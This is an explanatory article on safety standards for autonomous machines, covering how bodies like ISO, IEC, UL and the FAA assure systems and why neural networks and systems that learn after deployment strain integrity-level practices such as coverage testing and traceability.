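# Safety standards for autonomous systems and their limits when systems learn after deployment

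## What a safety standard asks for and how it gains force

A safety standard is a standards body's published requirements or recommended practice for making a product acceptably safe. Cars, aircraft, factory robots and medical devices each have their own standards, most of which were developed around machines that a person drove, flew or supervised. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (2025) adopts a definition of an autonomous system as one that makes and carries out a decision to reach a goal without full, direct human control.

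Most safety rules also rely on the product in use being the same as the one that was tested. Engineers test a design, the maker or an authority approves it, and the approval covers every copy. Many autonomous systems now contain software that learned its behaviour from data and can keep changing after the sale. Regulators of cars, aircraft and medical devices are still working out how far the original approval applies after such changes.

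### Hazard, risk and the words for checking

Much of the common vocabulary comes from two worldwide federations, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). They publish *Safety aspects* (2014), usually called Guide 51, for the committees that write safety standards. Its terms are easiest to follow with an example, such as a 300-kilogram robot cart that moves pallets around a warehouse where people also walk.

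A *hazard* is a potential source of harm, such as a heavy cart in motion. *Risk* combines the probability of harm with its severity. The probability depends on how often people stand in the cart's way, how often something goes wrong, and whether they can get clear in time. The cart is therefore the same hazard in a fenced aisle and a busy corridor, but the risk is far higher in the corridor.

Guide 51 defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and ties "tolerable" to the current values of society. Some risk always remains. The guide advises drafters to write "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet", because buyers take "safety" as a promise that there is no risk. It also sets an order for reducing risk. The designer first changes the design (for example, by making a cart lighter and slower), then adds protective devices (such as a bumper that cuts the motor), and only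 then relies on warnings, which people ignore. The guide also notes that a record with few or no accidents does not necessarily imply a low risk, which matters a good deal for new kinds of machine.

Electropedia, the IEC's online vocabulary, defines *verification* (2024) as confirming through objective evidence that a product meets its specified requirements. If the specification gives the cart two metres to stop, an engineer verifies it with a tape measure. Electropedia defines *validation* (2024) as confirming that the product meets the requirements of its intended use. To validate the cart, someone tests whether two metres is enough on a real warehouse floor, with dust and loose plastic wrap on it. A system can pass verification and fail validation, and much of the trouble with autonomous systems is of this kind.

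*Assurance* is the "grounds for justified confidence" that a claim has been or will be achieved, according to ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), a vocabulary that the two federations share with the engineering society IEEE. For the cart, the grounds for claiming that it will not hit a walking person might be the braking tests, floor trials and maintenance plan taken together. In the final draft that ISO/IEC/IEEE put to the vote, a claim must hold under stated conditions and for a stated duration, with limits on the uncertainty. "The cart is safe" does not meet these requirements, but "The cart stops within two metres on dry concrete, until its next brake service" comes much closer.

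### Standard, regulation, certificate, approval

The law distinguishes standards from regulations, though people use the words loosely. *Concepts, terms, definitions*, from the Croatian standards body HZN, describes a standard as a document that is based on consensus and approved by a recognised body. A regulation contains binding rules and comes from a public authority. The US government's International Trade Administration draws the same distinction from the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade, under which technical regulations are mandatory and standards are voluntary. The US Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards are regulations despite their name.

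A certificate is a statement by an independent body that something meets stated requirements. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) reserves "certification" for this third-party statement and calls the maker's own statement a "declaration". Conformity assessment is the general name for the checking, whoever does it. A certificate gives assurance but is not by itself a legal guarantee. The body that issued it repeats the checks to keep it valid, which ISO/IEC call surveillance, and may suspend or withdraw it when the product no longer meets the requirements.

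Electropedia's *approval* (2013) defines approval as permission to market or use a product for stated purposes or under stated conditions. Industries blur these distinctions in everyday speech. An aircraft's "type certificate" is an approval, and American carmakers "self-certify" by making what ISO and IEC call a declaration.

### Prescribing a test or asking for an argument

Guide 51 gives a good example of a requirement that anyone can check: a mobile machine travelling at 20 km/h must stop within a stated number of metres. A technician drives the machine, brakes and measures the stopping distance. The maker may use any brakes, since the guide recommends measurable performance over design descriptions, but the test and the number are fixed.

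UL 4600 is an American standard for autonomous products such as driverless cars. According to UL's summary, the maker must build a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. The standard prescribes the topics the case must address, including risk analysis, data integrity and validation of the autonomous functions. The case must also allow for having no human operator to step in after a fault. The standard sets no pass mark for safety and no acceptable level of risk.

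Engineers call the braking rule prescriptive and the UL 4600 rule goal-based; *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes UL 4600 as a "non-prescriptive assurance framework". The practical difference is who assesses the risk. Under Guide 51, drafters must settle whether the committee or the maker does so. For the braking rule, the committee assessed the risk when it decided that stopping distance matters and how much of it people can tolerate. UL 4600 leaves the assessment to the maker, which makes sense for a product whose hazards no committee could list in advance.

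The drawback is that conformity becomes harder to interpret. According to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, an unofficial guide by one of the standard's principal contributors, UL 4600 requires an independent assessor, but that assessor may work for the maker and mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and traceable. Two companies could both conform and run quite different risks, whereas a required stopping distance is the same for every company.

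### Who writes standards, and how

ISO and IEC write standards through committees of national bodies. ISO takes a document through six stages:

1. **Proposal.** Members of the relevant committee vote for three months on whether to start. A simple majority must agree, and at least five members must actively support the work and nominate experts.
2. **Preparation.** A working group of experts, who sit as individuals and not as national delegates, writes successive working drafts.
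3. **Committee.** National members comment on a committee draft until they reach consensus. ISO's handbook for delegates, ISO (2020), marks this stage as optional.
4. **Enquiry.** All member bodies vote on the draft international standard over three months. It passes if two thirds of the committee's participating members favour it and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are negative.
5. **Approval.** The final draft goes to a two-month yes-or-no vote with the same thresholds.
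6. **Publication.**

AI Standards Hub, a British project that follows standards for artificial intelligence, finds broadly the same six stages at other bodies. The assurance vocabulary with the strict definition of a claim went through the last stages in 2025. Voting on its final draft ran from 21 July to 15 September, and the standard was published in December. IEEE states in the foreword that it does not independently test or verify the information in its standards, so a published standard records agreement among the experts and the voting members.

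Other bodies differ mainly in who votes. SAE International, originally a society of automotive engineers, uses technical committees whose members take part as individuals. EUROCAE, the European body for aviation equipment standards, draws its working group members from industry. EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence* lists officers from Airbus and Thales for the group writing ED-324, a document on aeronautical systems that use machine learning. SAE is developing the same document as ARP6983. EUROCAE still lists it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026.

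UL Standards & Engagement, the non-profit that issues UL 4600, relies on a voting panel that includes manufacturers, insurers, universities, a consumer organisation and government agencies. It revises the standard as needed, which the panel expected to be every year or two. A separate for-profit company, also called UL, sells assessments, but makers don't have to buy them from it.

In the European Union, three recognised bodies (CEN, CENELEC and ETSI) write the standards, which take six years on average. Eunews' *Technical standards for businesses* (2026) describes an October 2026 European Commission proposal to cut this to four years, partly through binding deadlines. Parliament and Council have yet to adopt it. Even four years is much longer than manufacturers take to update software.

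### How a voluntary document gains force

A standard gains force most directly when a law cites it. *Technical barriers to trade*, from Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT), notes that a standard may become a technical regulation if the law mandates it. American vehicle rules do this piecemeal, incorporating particular SAE test procedures by reference.

The European Union usually takes a softer approach, which *UE vrea să taie 300 milioane de euro pe an*, an article in the Romanian outlet Gândul, explains using toys. The law can require that a toy be safe without listing the tests, and the standard supplies them. Following a recognised standard gives a maker a ready way to prove that it meets the law. A maker may use another method, but then has to show that the method satisfies the legal requirement. Of roughly 27,000 European standards, 3,650 are "harmonised" with EU legislation in this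 way. They are formally voluntary, but a small company with no testing staff will rarely find it worthwhile to use another method.

Most standards are for sale, which is hard to reconcile with their role in law. European courts have ruled that standards EU law refers to are part of that law and must be free to read. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* reports that the October proposal would write this into legislation and set up free repositories.

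Regulators can also recognise a standard without making it law. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a list of recognised standards, and a device maker that declares conformity to one can usually submit less test data. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts DO-178C, the aviation industry's standard for airborne software, as one way to show that software meets its rules. Applicants may propose another method, though few have reason to.

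Contracts can also make a standard binding between companies. If a carmaker's contract requires the supplier of a braking computer to follow ISO 26262, the road-vehicle standard for electronic faults, the standard binds the supplier as firmly as the price does. ISO/IEC/IEEE observe that in a two-party deal, the buyer often has the authority to approve.

Finally, a standard can gain force in court after somebody has been hurt. In a negligence case, the question is whether the maker took reasonable care. A published standard is good evidence of what careful makers do, but American courts generally don't treat it as conclusive. In the classic case, *T.J. Hooper* (1932), barges were lost in a storm while being towed by tugs that had no working radio to receive the weather forecast. Most tug owners at the time did not supply radios either, but the appeals court still held the owner liable, reasoning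 that a whole industry can lag behind what prudence requires. The case concerned custom rather than a written standard, but the same reasoning means that a maker can meet every clause of a standard and still lose.

### Why the rules differ from field to field

Safety standards differ between fields partly for physical reasons. A car can often pull over when its computer fails, but an airliner cannot. Standards also differ because of who is exposed to the risk. Guide 51 notes that an employer can control risk through training and protective equipment, neither of which can be counted on in a home or a public place. The remaining differences are historical. Each field has its own regulator with its own powers, and its standards adapted to what that regulator would accept.

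| Field | Where | Who approves | Before or after sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road | EU | A national authority grants type approval, which covers every vehicle built to the design | Before |
| Road | US | Nobody; the maker certifies its own vehicles, and the federal road-safety agency can order a recall | After |
| Air (airliners) | US and EU | The FAA or the EU Aviation Safety Agency certifies the design | Before |
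| Medical | US | The FDA clears or approves most devices of moderate or high risk | Before |
| Medical | EU | A notified body, an independent certifier that a government designates, for all but most of the lowest-risk devices | Before |
| Industrial machinery | EU | The maker declares conformity; a notified body steps in for some listed dangerous machines | Before, with market checks after |
| Industrial machinery | US | No federal approval for most machines; workplace inspectors can cite the employer | After |

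When an authority has approved a particular design, any change raises the question of whether the approval still covers it. An American carmaker doesn't face that question when it changes a design, but it may face a recall if the change turns out to be a defect.

### What a trained model is

A trained model is software whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called parameters, which a training procedure adjusts using example data until the outputs are good enough. Nobody writes down the rule such a model uses to tell a pedestrian from a lamp post. Any such rule is spread across thousands or millions of parameters, so an assessor cannot check it line by line against a requirement.

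An assessor of a trained model has to know what it will do with an input that nobody has tried, and the evidence for that has to come largely from data. EUROCAE attributes the difference from other avionics software to "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities", but a model with fixed parameters can give the same output for the same input every time. Standards bodies have less practice with evidence that comes from data. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2025), a survey of the field, found data-driven assurance still relatively uncommon in safety standards. ISO/PAS 8800, one of the first documents to cover trained models in cars, appeared in December 2024, and ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024) already marks it for revision. Because the parameters determine the behaviour, retraining can change what a vehicle does on the road without anyone editing the program around the model.

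## The ways an autonomous system can change after release

A product can stop matching the version that someone tested when it is retrained, when it adjusts its own parameters as it works, or when its surroundings change while its software stays the same. These cases differ in what changes, who decides on the change, whether all units change together, and whether anyone tests the result before the system acts.

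### Four conditions

Suppose the warehouse cart uses a trained model to detect people in its camera images. If the model is *frozen*, its parameters do not change while the cart is in use. The cart's behaviour still varies, because the images vary and the software may keep track of someone for a few seconds after they walk behind a rack. That record disappears when the cart restarts, and the maker tested the cart with this feature working.

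A facilities manager who has never heard of the model then fits dimmer lights in the warehouse and issues dark overalls. This is *drift*, a change in the operating environment or inputs that makes a system's earlier test results less representative. The model's parameters are the same, but tests with orange vests under bright lights are now weaker evidence. Engineers often call this "model drift", as does ISO/IEC's *AI system life cycle processes*, although the model itself has not changed. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, summarises a UN catalogue of 23 risks of using AI in cars, which includes both "distribution shift" and "concept drift". As these terms are usually used, the overalls are a distribution shift, because the inputs look different. Concept drift would occur if the warehouse decided that a flashing lamp now meant "stop" instead of "slow down", so that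 the same image called for a different response.

*Offline retraining* means training a new version separately from the product in use, then testing it and releasing it as an update. The maker collects images from the dim warehouse, trains on them in its own data centre, tests the new version and sends it to the carts. All the carts end up with the same parameters, but some get them later if the maker starts with a few carts or an owner postpones the update. While two versions are in service, anyone investigating an accident has to find out which one the cart was running.

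A system that uses *in-service learning* changes its own parameters during operation, without a release step between learning and use. The cart might adjust them whenever a worker presses its stop button. Two carts from the same production line will then start to behave differently as they work in different aisles, and each will use its new parameters around people before anyone has tested them.

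| Condition | What changes | Who decides | All units together? | Tested before it acts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | Nothing | The maker, before sale | All stay the same | Yes |
| Frozen model in a drifting environment | The surroundings or inputs | Often nobody connected with the maker | No, it varies by site | Only if someone notices and tests again |
| Offline retraining | The parameters, at each release | The maker | Yes, once the rollout is complete | Yes |
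| In-service learning | The parameters, during use | The maker chooses the learning procedure, but nobody approves each change | No, unless units share what they learn | No |

### What official texts mean by learning

ISO/IEC 22989, *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), is the international vocabulary for the field, and Europe has adopted it without modification. It defines continuous learning as incremental training that continues while an AI system is in operation. AKIT's *continuous learning*, an entry in an Estonian glossary, reproduces this definition and gives "continual learning" and "lifelong learning" as synonyms. The vocabulary has a separate clause on retraining, which suggests that the committee saw it as a distinct subject.

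The definition specifies when training happens but not where. Read literally, it covers both a cart that learns on the warehouse floor and a data centre that trains every night on images from carts in use. *Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022) interprets it as excluding offline learning. The word "incremental" doesn't settle whether offline learning counts, because *Domain Generalization through Meta-Learning* (2024), a survey of machine-learning methods, uses it for gradual training on new data and notes that this can happen online or offline.

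A UN text on AI in car safety systems, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, defines continuous learning in nearly the same words as ISO/IEC, as incremental training during operation. It gives the term a narrower meaning, however, by adding that such training does not happen in the field in regulated safety systems. Retraining produces a new version, which needs fresh verification, validation and assessment before release under the UN's rule on software updates. The AI working group of WP.29, the UN forum that writes vehicle regulations, updated its list of terms in May 2026, and GlobalAutoRegs describes the list as a living document. The group's main reference document is still a draft, which GlobalAutoRegs reports is due by June 2027.

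The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* instead classifies AI by who controls the algorithm. The designer directly controls *learned AI*, which stays static in operation, while *learning AI* adapts in the operating environment. A system is still learned AI if the designer retrains it on recorded flight data and deploys an updated version, provided that each version goes through safety assurance. Drift doesn't make it learning AI either. The FAA expects designers to allow for the range of conditions a product will meet over its life, and it handles departures from that range through the same in-service monitoring it uses for other equipment. In learning AI, the learning mechanism is part of the product, so nobody can qualify each version, and the assurance has to address the learning itself. The FAA regards this as an ongoing research topic that may need new regulations.

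These texts lead to different classifications when a maker retrains its system every night on data from its fleet. On a literal reading of ISO/IEC's definition, this is continuous learning. Under the UN text, the maker is producing new versions, and under the FAA's roadmap, the system is learned AI with frequent updates.

Software engineers' terminology adds to the confusion. Full Stack Deep Learning's *Continual Learning*, a course for practitioners, uses the term for training a sequence of models on data from a product in use, with offline tests as part of the loop. TechTarget's *Why continuous training is essential in MLOps* calls "continuous training" a somewhat misleading name for regular retraining. A company could therefore advertise continual learning in a product whose parameters never change between releases.

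None of these definitions depends on whether all units change together. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UN working party on automated vehicles touched on this point before its May 2021 session. One speaker listed continuous learning at the level of the vehicle identification number, meaning in a single car rather than the whole fleet, among the issues that regulators had yet to address. The distinction matters for type approval, which relies on cars of one design being alike.

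### Five hard cases

**A map update.** A driverless car's map may show where the lanes and traffic lights are. A new map from the maker involves no training, so neither ISO/IEC's definition nor the FAA's "learning AI" applies. The car may still drive differently, and a lane drawn a metre out of place could put it on the kerb. Adding a new town to the map also enlarges the car's operational design domain, the stated conditions (places, speeds, weather, traffic) in which it is meant to operate. The update is most like a software release, because the maker decides on it and can test it first. The case is harder if cars draw the map themselves and share it with one another unchecked, though a surveyor can still check the map against the road.

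**Calibration of one unit's sensors.** A camera mounted half a degree off needs a correction, which the car may estimate as it drives. This differs from in-service learning because the angle has a true value outside the software, which a technician can measure with a target board. The maker can also decide in advance what range of corrections to accept, and test the car across that range. The four questions don't separate calibration from in-service learning, because the correction applies to one car, changes in service, and nobody approves it.

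An adaptive controller tunes a few gains, which are numbers that set how strongly it reacts to an error, such as how hard a drone's motors respond when a gust tilts it. It changes these gains in flight so that the drone still flies steadily after picking up a parcel. Unlike a camera angle, a gain has no true value to measure. The right gain is the one that makes the drone fly well, and training adjusts a neural network by the same sort of criterion. The controller also adapts in the operating environment, as learning AI does in the FAA's sense of the term.

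The FAA's worry that nobody can qualify each version applies much less here, however. Ten settings for each of three gains, all held within fixed limits, give 1,000 combinations, which a maker can simulate. Ten settings for each of a thousand parameters would give 10^1000, which is too many to simulate. But a controller that is stable at every fixed setting can become unstable while its gains are changing, so the maker also has to test the tuning as it runs.

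A robot can change after release by storing memories, even if its weights (the parameters of its neural network) stay fixed. For example, a household robot with a frozen model might keep written notes, such as "the blue bowl is the dog's" or "unplug the kettle by pulling the cord", which its software feeds back to the model as input. ISO/IEC's definition does not apply because there is no training, and the model is static in the FAA's sense. Yet two robots running the same version may do different things in the same kitchen, and nobody tests a note before a robot acts on it. The kettle note works much like a dangerous learned skill. A person can read and delete notes, which is an advantage over weights, but reading a note does not reveal everything the model will do with it.

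**A fleet can upload data for weekly retraining.** *AdaptAV* (Zhu, Ungrupulithaya and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system of this kind that retrains continuously. A car has to process images quickly, so it runs a small model, which performs poorly on unfamiliar scenes. The cars upload data, a larger and more accurate model in the cloud guides the small model's retraining, and the cars receive and use the new version.

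Training done entirely away from the cars counts as offline retraining, even at a weekly rate, only if a new version can be rejected before it is sent to them. An engineer can make that decision, or an automatic test can, using thresholds that somebody is accountable for. If every result goes straight to the cars, they run parameters that nobody has assessed, just as if each had learned alone. A bad result would also reach the whole fleet at once, whereas a vehicle that learns alone can only spoil its own behaviour. The FAA notes that the need to assure each update limits how often a designer can issue one, and a weekly schedule leaves little time for that assurance.

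The release step is therefore a better dividing line than the place or time of training. From here on, "learning" by itself means any adjustment of parameters from data, including training before sale. "In-service learning" means learning in which the new parameters take effect without a release step. It includes the adaptive controller, which is an unusually testable example, and weekly retraining with no test before the new parameters take effect. It excludes map updates and calibration. It also excludes stored memories, because they leave the parameters fixed, but any objection to in-service learning based on units becoming different from one another or on untested behaviour applies to stored memories too.

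### What fielded systems do in 2025 and 2026

The best evidence on current practice is for road vehicles, and it suggests that makers freeze their models and replace them with versions retrained offline. The UN text states this explicitly for regulated safety systems. Other software in a car could still adapt while in use, for example by learning a driver's preferred cabin temperature.

Carmakers have described their work in the same way for some years. When the suppliers' and carmakers' associations presented CLEPA and OICA's *Industry Position on usage of AI Machine Learning* (2023) to UN regulators, an expert from the UN's telecommunications agency praised it for highlighting good practice in developing, testing, freezing and deploying software. In an earlier discussion of FIA's *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a paper from the international motoring federation, the carmakers'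 expert agreed that a new version of AI software relevant to type approval itself needs approval. These are the industry's own accounts to its regulators, not inspectors' findings.

Despite its title, *Improving While Deployed* (2026) describes an offline method, which retrains a driving model on existing fleet logs. When a human driver takes over from the car, the driver's actions often come too late to be a good example of how to avoid the problem. The method therefore works out better targets for the moments before the takeover, uses a scoring model to choose among them, and trains the driving model on the result. This needs no manual labelling of trajectories and no extra computation in the car. In simulated difficult scenarios, the retrained model did substantially better than both the deployed model and one trained to copy the drivers directly. Makers could deliver the updates over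 the air. Less manual work per update makes frequent releases easier to train, but testing each one takes as much work as before.

Aviation's main example is also a model trained before release. According to the FAA, the newest standards for the system that warns pilots of a possible mid-air collision replace the older scenario-based design with risk models developed through machine learning.

In-service learning on physical machines appears mostly in research. *Green Resilience of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025), a doctoral dissertation, studies systems that learn from the people they work with, one data point at a time, and looks for ways to keep performance acceptable during learning. *Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems* (2023) is aimed at military uses. It argues that a system's operating environment always differs from its training data, and that online retraining can use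 this difference to improve the system. The main danger it identifies is catastrophic forgetting, in which a system loses old abilities as it learns new ones. Its proposed architecture therefore combines retraining with monitoring and repeated certification, but its experiments tested only the monitoring and retraining.

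## Integrity levels: standards built around faults

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on electronic and software functions working correctly and failing safely. The warehouse cart relies on such a function if its bumper sends a signal that cuts the motor, because a broken wire or a programming mistake could stop the signal. Standards for functional safety require the maker to find the hazards, grade each safety function by the risk it controls, and develop it with matching rigour. The grading works as well for a trained model as for ordinary software, but many of the required practices were designed for software that one person wrote and another can read.

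### IEC 61508 and its failure rates

Until the 1980s, industrial plants ran their safety functions on electromechanical relays. According to *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a Norwegian university text, many engineers resisted the programmable controllers that followed, arguing that software was harder to understand and verify than wiring, that its faults could stay hidden for long periods, and that people could change it too easily. IEC 61508, first published in 1998, set out how to use such controllers safely. The current edition dates from 2010, and standards for several other industries, including ISO 26262 for road vehicles, build on it.

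Suppose the pressure in a chemical tank rises dangerously about once a year, and the company can tolerate the tank reaching a dangerous state no more than about once in 200 years. An automatic shutdown must then fail no more than once in every 200 times it is needed, which puts it in safety integrity level (SIL) 2 of four.

| Level | Chance of failing when needed (rarely used functions) | Dangerous failures per hour (frequent or continuous functions) | Upper hourly limit as one failure in |
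|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 hours (11 years) |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 1 million hours (114 years) |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10 million hours (1,140 years) |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 100 million hours (11,400 years) |

The hourly bands apply to functions that have to act at least once a year on average, so they would cover a cart that stops for people all day.

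These numbers suit hardware, which wears out at rates that engineers can estimate. Software doesn't wear out, but a programming mistake causes the same failure every time the same conditions arise, which IEC 61508 calls a systematic failure. Since nobody can look up a failure rate for mistakes, the standard controls them by recommending techniques for specifying, writing and testing software, with more techniques and stronger recommendations at higher levels. For example, Lundteigen's version of one table highly recommends a strongly typed programming language at every level, but highly recommends systematic checks for error-prone language features only at SIL 3 and 4.

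### Grading a braking failure with and without a driver

ISO 26262 grades hazards from A to D, with D the strictest, and leaves minor ones to ordinary quality management. ISO sells the standard, but textbooks and papers widely reproduce its grading scheme. An analyst rates three things:

- **Severity**, from S1 (light to moderate injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries).
- **Exposure**, from E1 (very rare situations) to E4 (situations that arise on almost every drive).
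- **Controllability**, from C1 (at least 99% of drivers or other road users could avoid harm) through C2 (at least 90%) to C3 (fewer than 90%).

Each scale also has a zero class, and a hazard rated zero on any scale is not graded. The standard includes a lookup table, but adding the three numbers gives the same result. A total of 10 is grade D, 9 is C, 8 is B, 7 is A, and anything lower is quality management.

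Suppose a car's computer fails to apply the brakes as the car approaches stationary traffic at 60 km/h. The crash could kill someone, so severity is S3. Cars come up behind stationary traffic on almost every trip, so exposure is E4. The driver can still brake, because the pedal works the brakes through a separate connection, and trials show that 95% of drivers press it in time, so controllability is C2. The total is 9, which gives the braking function grade C.

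In a driverless version of the car, the passengers have no brake pedal, and people sitting in the queue ahead can't get out of the way. Controllability becomes C3, the total rises to 10, and the grade becomes D. The brakes, the road and the likely injuries are the same as before, but the driver was providing part of the risk reduction, and the electronics now have to provide all of it. The target for random hardware failures tightens from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁸ per hour, and the standard recommends more demanding software techniques.

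How much the grade changes depends on how much the driver could have done to avoid the crash. If the pedal had run through the same failed computer, few drivers could have prevented it, so the hazard would have been grade D from the start and removing the driver would not have changed the grade.

### How DO-178C grades airborne software

DO-178C, the aviation software standard, grades software by the worst effect its failure could have on the aircraft. The levels run from A, where failure could contribute to a catastrophe, to E, where it has no effect on safety. The developer must meet 71 objectives at level A, 69 at B, 62 at C, 26 at D and none at E.

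Airliner rules require catastrophic failures to be extremely improbable, which regulators interpret as about one per billion flight hours. DO-178C doesn't turn this into a failure rate for software, for the same reason that IEC 61508 doesn't. DO-178C relies on evidence about how the software was developed, and two kinds of this evidence matter a good deal for trained models.

One is traceability, which means the developer links every requirement to the code that implements it and every piece of code to a requirement. The developer can then find requirements that were never implemented, and code without a requirement, which may do something nobody asked for.

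Structural coverage measures how much of the code the tests have exercised. At level C, the tests must run every statement. At level B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage, in which the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. If a program deploys the thrust reversers only when the wheels are on the ground and the throttle is idle, three tests are enough, one with both conditions true and two with only one of them true.

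### What breaks when the software is a neural network

The code that runs a neural network mostly multiplies and adds numbers, and the same lines could be used to detect pedestrians or tumours. An engineer can trace those lines to the requirement "run the network", but not to "stop for a person in a wheelchair". The network's parameters determine whether it stops for wheelchairs, and each parameter may affect many other outputs.

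ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on the use of AI in safety functions, explains the problem in more detail. The Bureau of Indian Standards published the full text unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). In training, the choice of data largely replaces the written specification, so there are no separate statements of behaviour to trace. Fixes for different hazards are also harder to keep separate. In ordinary software, engineers usually design each fix so that it doesn't interfere with the others, and test it separately, but training images added to deal with one hazard can change how the network handles the rest. Every retraining is therefore a change to the whole function, even if the maker only wanted to improve detection at night.

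**Structural coverage.** Suppose the cart uses a tiny network with a single input, the height *h* in metres of whatever is in front of it. The network has two internal units, *a* and *b*:

```
a = max(0, h − 1)
b = max(0, h − 2)
score = a − 3b
if score > 0.3: stop, otherwise drive on
```

Training produced the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 0.3. A tester tries the first three objects in this table, and the cart does the right thing each time.

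| Object | *h* | *a* | *b* | Score | Cart | Tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low box | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Drives on | Yes |
| Adult | 1.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | Stops | Yes |
| Tall adult in a helmet | 2.1 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | Stops | Yes |
| Crouching worker | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | Drives on | No |
| Worker with an upright ladder | 2.6 | 1.6 | 0.6 | −0.2 | Drives on | No |

The three tests run every line, take both outcomes of the final decision and use both sides of each "max". That is full coverage even by level A's measure, and each internal unit has been active at least once. Yet the cart will run into the crouching worker and the worker with the ladder. If retraining changes the 3 to a 2, the cart will stop for the worker with the ladder, but the three tests will still pass with the same coverage.

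Full coverage doesn't prove that ordinary code is correct either, but a gap in coverage shows which code is untested. If a programmer had written a line to handle crouching workers, a coverage tool would show whether any test had run it. The network has no separate lines of code for special cases, so the tool can't show which ones are untested. TR 5469 notes that deep networks typically have no branching statements, and that the difficulty shifts to covering the range of possible inputs.

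An engineer could find both errors in the tiny network by reading its four numbers, but a real detector may have millions. According to a draft amendment to the European standard for railway software, reviewers can't analyse the structure of trained software, so they don't know what coverage their tests achieve, and they can't make up for this with static analysis, which checks code without running it. The draft, published as a preview in iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications* and open for comment until June 2026, adds guidance on AI but leaves the standard's technical requirements unchanged.

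### Which techniques still work

*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) sorted the 75 software techniques in Part 6 of the standard by whether they applied to machine learning directly, after adaptation or not at all. A significant part applied directly. Most of these were black-box techniques, such as testing values at the edge of a permitted range, which don't depend on how the software was built. The techniques that didn't apply tended to assume a language like C, in which a programmer writes out the steps. The paper suggested that the standard define techniques by their intent, so that developers of trained models could meet the same aim by other means.

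*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) went through Part 6 of ISO 26262 requirement by requirement, proposing adaptations and identifying requirements that machine learning needed but the standard lacked. The standard's second edition, published later that year, did not address machine learning. Carmakers addressed it instead through separate documents, ISO 21448 on hazards that occur without a fault and ISO/PAS 8800 on AI in road vehicles.

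TR 5469 repeated the exercise for IEC 61508 with a similar result. Nine of the ten techniques in IEC 61508's table on testing software modules carry over to AI, and the tenth, formal verification, carries over only in part. Rules on programming languages and coding style work for the libraries that run a neural network but are very difficult to apply to the network itself.

These counts can make the gap look smaller than it is, because the techniques are not interchangeable. Black-box tests show what the software does on chosen inputs, and tracing and reading are meant to catch what the tests missed. Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, conclude that rules for selecting measures by integrity level can hardly be adopted for machine learning. They propose that makers instead argue, case by case, that their chosen measures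 are sufficient.

### Does IEC 61508 forbid AI?

IEC 61508 mentions artificial intelligence in a table of software design techniques. Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, report that the table rates "artificial intelligence – fault correction" as not recommended at SIL 2 to 4, and gives the same rating to "dynamic reconfiguration", in which a system rearranges itself while running. *AI at work* (2021) reports that the entry for AI is neutral at SIL 1. "Not recommended" is a strong warning, but a maker may still use the technique after justifying it to the assessor.

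People have read these entries in different ways. Lundteigen concludes that the 2010 edition does not permit AI. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) treats learning as a form of dynamic reconfiguration, and therefore as something that current standards prohibit or strongly discourage. Braband, of the train maker Siemens Mobility, and Schäbe, of the certifier TÜV Rheinland, read both entries more narrowly, as being about how a control system reacts to its own faults. So in their view, a trained model that does the controlling is a feature and falls outside them.

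The narrower reading fits the text better. The standard's explanation of the AI entry describes rules that engineers derive from the specification and check against it, which sounds like the expert systems of the 1990s. But the narrower reading doesn't help makers much, because a trained model still has to meet the requirements on specification, simplicity and verification that apply to all safety software. For in-service learning, the broader reading is more persuasive, since a robot that rewrites its own parameters is fairly literally reconfiguring itself. TR 5469 makes this connection for robots that learn individually, but says a managed process can handle regular updates. It also says both entries are under review.

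Braband and Schäbe suggest treating a trained model's errors as random failures and giving the model a share of the failure rate allowed for the whole function. For example, a SIL 2 detector that may fail dangerously once in a million hours and processes ten images a second would process 36 billion images in that time. If every missed image were dangerous, it could miss only about one of them. One missed image rarely causes an accident, so the real requirement is looser, but calculating how much looser requires knowing how errors cluster from one image to the next.

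Experience in service could be used instead of analysing the model. If a system runs for *n* hours without a dangerous failure, its true rate of dangerous failures is below about 3/*n* per hour with 95% confidence. Showing a rate below 10⁻⁸ per hour, the upper limit of SIL 4, therefore takes about 300 million failure-free hours. A fleet of 10,000 carts running day and night would need more than three years to reach that total, and the carts would have to run the same model throughout.

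### What TR 5469 proposes

ISO and IEC published TR 5469 in January 2024. It contains no requirements, but it sorts AI technology into three classes by how far existing standards can cover it. *Class I* technology can meet those standards as they stand. *Class II* technology can't meet them fully, but additional methods can fill the gap. For *Class III*, nobody knows a sufficient set of methods. A component may contain more than one class, since the libraries that run a neural network can be Class I while the trained network is Class II or III.

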